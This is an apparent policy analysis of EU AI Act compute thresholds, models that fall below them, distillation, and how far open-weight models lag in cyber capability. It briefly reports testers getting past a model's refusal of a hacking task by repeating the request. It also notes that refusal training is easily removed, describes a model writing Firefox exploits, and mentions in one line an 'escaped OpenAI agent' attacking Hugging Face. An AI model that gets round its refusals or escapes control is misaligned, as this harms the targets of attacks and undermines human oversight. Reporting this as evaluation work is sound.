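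Those costs also fall on small suppliers, whereas the duties for models with systemic risk rarely do. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) similarly sees the wide-reaching rules as an open-ended risk for smaller providers outside the EU, which may have to appoint a European representative with real responsibilities and cannot always control where their output ends up.

Not all small firms oppose regulation. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies in Europe, complained after the Hugging Face breach that Europe had responded with silence. Its complaint was that there is too little enforcement against the largest developers, which makes sense for companies that build on those developers' models and would suffer from their failures.

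Listed developers could gain more from their relationship with the regulator than from their rivals' costs. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories of the Code to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently, which gives them regular access to the officials who enforce it. But 21 companies of very different sizes have signed, so the advantage isn't limited to the leading firms, and Meta evidently did not think it was worth signing for.

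Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

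The suit is relevant to whether companies or legislatures should set the pace of AI development, although it does not concern designation and an allegation is not evidence that customers paid more or got worse products. Four competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking the law and may be tempted to protect their profits. They do not need an agreement if a legislature sets the same limit for all of them. Designating only a few firms makes either approach easier to arrange, because a few companies can coordinate in a way that hundreds cannot.

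No regulator appears to have published how much developers spend complying with the duties for their most capable models, or whether customers and investors trust listed developers more. Changes in market share would be hard to interpret even with good data, because the leading developers were already growing quickly before August 2026 for reasons that had little to do with the AI Act, and there is no large group of similar unlisted developers to compare them with.

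## Measurements of AI risk outside the designated group

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model known to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. EU legislators chose that figure as their threshold the same year, so it started near the top of the range of training compute. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has since searched new releases, benchmark leaderboards and download statistics for models above it. Its latest full tally, from mid-2025, lists 33 models from 12 developers. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch cannot rule them out.

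OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. The other developers include Meta, ByteDance and the oil company Saudi Aramco, which few people would call a lead firm in AI.

Only two models in the tally have compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and South Korea: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 is a third, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI describes it as the largest known training run. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch's 2026 data include no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, presumably because their developers disclose too little.

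Any count for late 2026 is an extrapolation. Developers announced roughly two models a month trained with more than 10^25 FLOP during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that pace, the total would have reached nearly 70 by December 2026. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models by the start of 2027, with a low case of 10 and a high case of 80.

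### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that continues, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run will be a fifth the size of the largest run next year and less than a hundredth the size of the largest run three years from now. Developers train a few models near the maximum and many more with far less compute, so a fixed threshold covers only the leaders at first and much of the industry a few years later.

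Cheaper chips let new developers enter the field. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a hypothetical training run that needs $50 million of chips today would need about $15 million of chips in three years.

The number of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP also rose earlier. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 21 releases in 2022 and 42 in 2023. They suggested that regulators might have to raise their thresholds to stay focused on the most advanced models.

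Forecasts also suggest that many models will exceed the compute thresholds now in use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch's middle scenario has 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with 61 in its low scenario and 528 in its high one. In that middle scenario, only about 11 models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A threshold set as a share of the largest run's compute would therefore keep the list short without any updates. But a model could then leave the list because a competitor had trained a bigger one, a feature of the AI Act that Hacker and colleagues criticise.

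The act requires the Commission to update its threshold when technology makes that necessary. In spring 2025 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should add benchmarks to it, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments, including France and Germany, had asked for one. The July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, and it appears to have stayed the same through early December.

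The threshold is hard to set partly because the two problems Regnier described call for opposite changes. The many models that had already passed it are a reason to raise it, but DeepSeek had also reached frontier abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

### Strong models below the threshold

Epoch combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These scores now correlate only loosely with Epoch's compute estimates.

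| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | No | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | 146 |
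| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored as well as Grok 4, which was released six months earlier, with an estimated hundredth of the training compute. Kimi is also far more capable than GPT-4, yet GPT-4 falls under the European presumption and Kimi does not. Epoch AI thinks its compute estimates are probably within a factor of ten of the true value for Kimi and a factor of thirty for Grok 4, so Kimi could be above the threshold. Errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, since several other Chinese models have similar estimates and scores. The index measures general ability and does not test for dangerous uses.

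The simplest explanation is more efficient training. Transformer reports that large AI companies spend heavily on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to an expensive run. These experiments do not count toward the threshold, so a developer that spends more on them and less on the final run lowers its official total, even if it does not intend to evade the rules.

Letting a model work longer on each problem also makes it more capable, and the act does not count that computation. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It scores 147, the same as OpenAI's larger o3, which Epoch puts above the threshold.

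Using such models can be very cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI agents get in a simulated attack on a company's network, giving each agent up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. At advertised prices, one run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. More attempts may not make up for weaker skills, since V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack as an Anthropic model seven months older.

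Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than the Commission's one-third rule allows for modified models. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone who has the weights (a model's internal parameters) can often undo this training easily. When V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without undoing this training, by repeating the request a few times.

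Regulators could try to check developers' compute figures from outside. Epoch sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An official who suspected a developer of underreporting could not prove it this way and would need the company's training records.

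### A biology model outside the category

Some models fall outside the designated group because of what they do. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

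ESM3's reported training compute is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the AI Act's annex mentions biological sequences as a relevant type of input. But the model must first count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines base this on training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, which seems to mean human language. ESM3 generates only proteins, so it probably doesn't qualify.

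Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judge, without having run an experiment, that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. Other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

The compute figure may also belong to a different version of ESM3 than the one they name, which is the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, and is free to download. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so with the 771 billion tokens they report, the smallest version would have needed about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The largest, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed about 4.5 × 10^23, much closer to their figure. If the figure belongs to the largest version, the downloadable one is below even 10^23, and dropping the language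 requirement would not bring it into the category.

EvolutionaryScale keeps the two larger versions on its own servers behind a safety filter, so the version that anyone can copy is the least powerful.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gives a developer capability that its compute total does not reflect. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

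According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor.

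Both sides have an interest in their account, since American officials want to protect their country's lead and Chinese developers want credit for their own research. The timing of releases is also inconclusive. A company can distil a model only after it comes out, so a lag of a few months fits the American account, but it would also fit a company that worked out the same methods independently. It would be better evidence to see what happens after a developer abruptly cuts off access, because the gap should then widen if distillation is the main cause.

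Distillation matters for designation because the capability comes from a designated developer's model. A designated developer that detects and blocks bulk copying of its model's answers reduces risk at undesignated companies. The AI Act requires designated developers to protect their models against cyberattacks, but that duty seems aimed at theft, and a distiller may be a paying customer.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

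Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a rough guide to how fast abilities spread beyond the leading companies. They are not necessarily unlisted, because a developer that offers one in Europe has the full duties for systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. These duties fall on the developer, which can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once the weights are public.

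| Measurement | When | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch) | January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photos (Epoch) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
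| Cyber skills (Epoch) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in late 2026 was thus about half a year in the two areas with recent tests. The figures for September and October come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It is unclear whether the gap is closing, because AISI saw it narrow in cyber skills, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a slight widening in general ability.

The measured lag depends on the choice of test at least as much as on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably more reliable. AISI's comparison also came before any open model had matched the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made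 in April 2026.

The most concrete evidence of danger concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Browser makers often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could read such fixes for Firefox and write working attacks against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, while under attack from the escaped OpenAI agent.

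As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk covered some closed models but reportedly no open ones.

A developer can still limit the danger before it publishes a model. In October 2026 Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot did this to limit misuse, and no regulator is known to have required it.

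The measure was modest. K3.1 Pro failed about twice as many of the tests as it would have otherwise, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. The effect of removing the material may last longer than that of training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills. K3.1 Pro still performed well. On 3 December it led open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

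### Risk that moved and risk that was always outside

Very little of the risk described here clearly moved because of a listing, so it would barely count toward m in the break-even formula. ESM3 is outside the designated group because of how the Commission defines a general-purpose model. Open models below the threshold were already common before the European duties existed. In Rahman and colleagues' April 2024 count, 38 of the 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP were downloadable, and 86 percent of those had used less than 10^24 FLOP. More efficient training and distillation save money, so developers would pursue them without any law.

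Risk that was always outside the list limits how much good the list can do, though it does not make the list harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listed developers account for a risk of 1 and everyone else for 0.5. If listing cuts the listed developers' risk by 40 percent and no activity moves to unlisted developers, total risk falls from 1.5 to 1.1, or by 27 percent. An official who looked only at the listed developers would overstate the percentage reduction in total risk by half.

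No published evidence appears to show that any developer has stayed below a threshold on purpose, though some may have. Qureshi and colleagues cite a 2023 warning that developers might exploit loopholes, but the warning is not evidence that any did.

The compute estimates do not suggest avoidance either. Banks clustered just under the size limits in American law, but the strong Chinese models below the European threshold used an estimated 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the threshold. A company trying to train the best model it could while staying under the threshold would presumably get closer to it. DeepSeek also had less computing power than its American competitors, which is enough to explain a smaller training run. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, crossed the threshold in September 2025, a month after the duties began.

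Epoch's compute estimates make Z.ai look more suspicious, but they are unreliable. They put GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the later GLM-4.7, from December 2025, at 4.4 × 10^24. The first figure comes from the benchmark method that misplaced Qwen-2.5, and the second may be wrong by a factor of ten. Errors this large prevent researchers from repeating the test that worked for banks, whose assets are public and exact.

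The AI Office could do better, because providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. It could collect their compute figures and check whether models cluster just below the 10^25 threshold. However, the act exempts free and open-source models below the threshold from that duty, and those include many of the models the check would need to cover.
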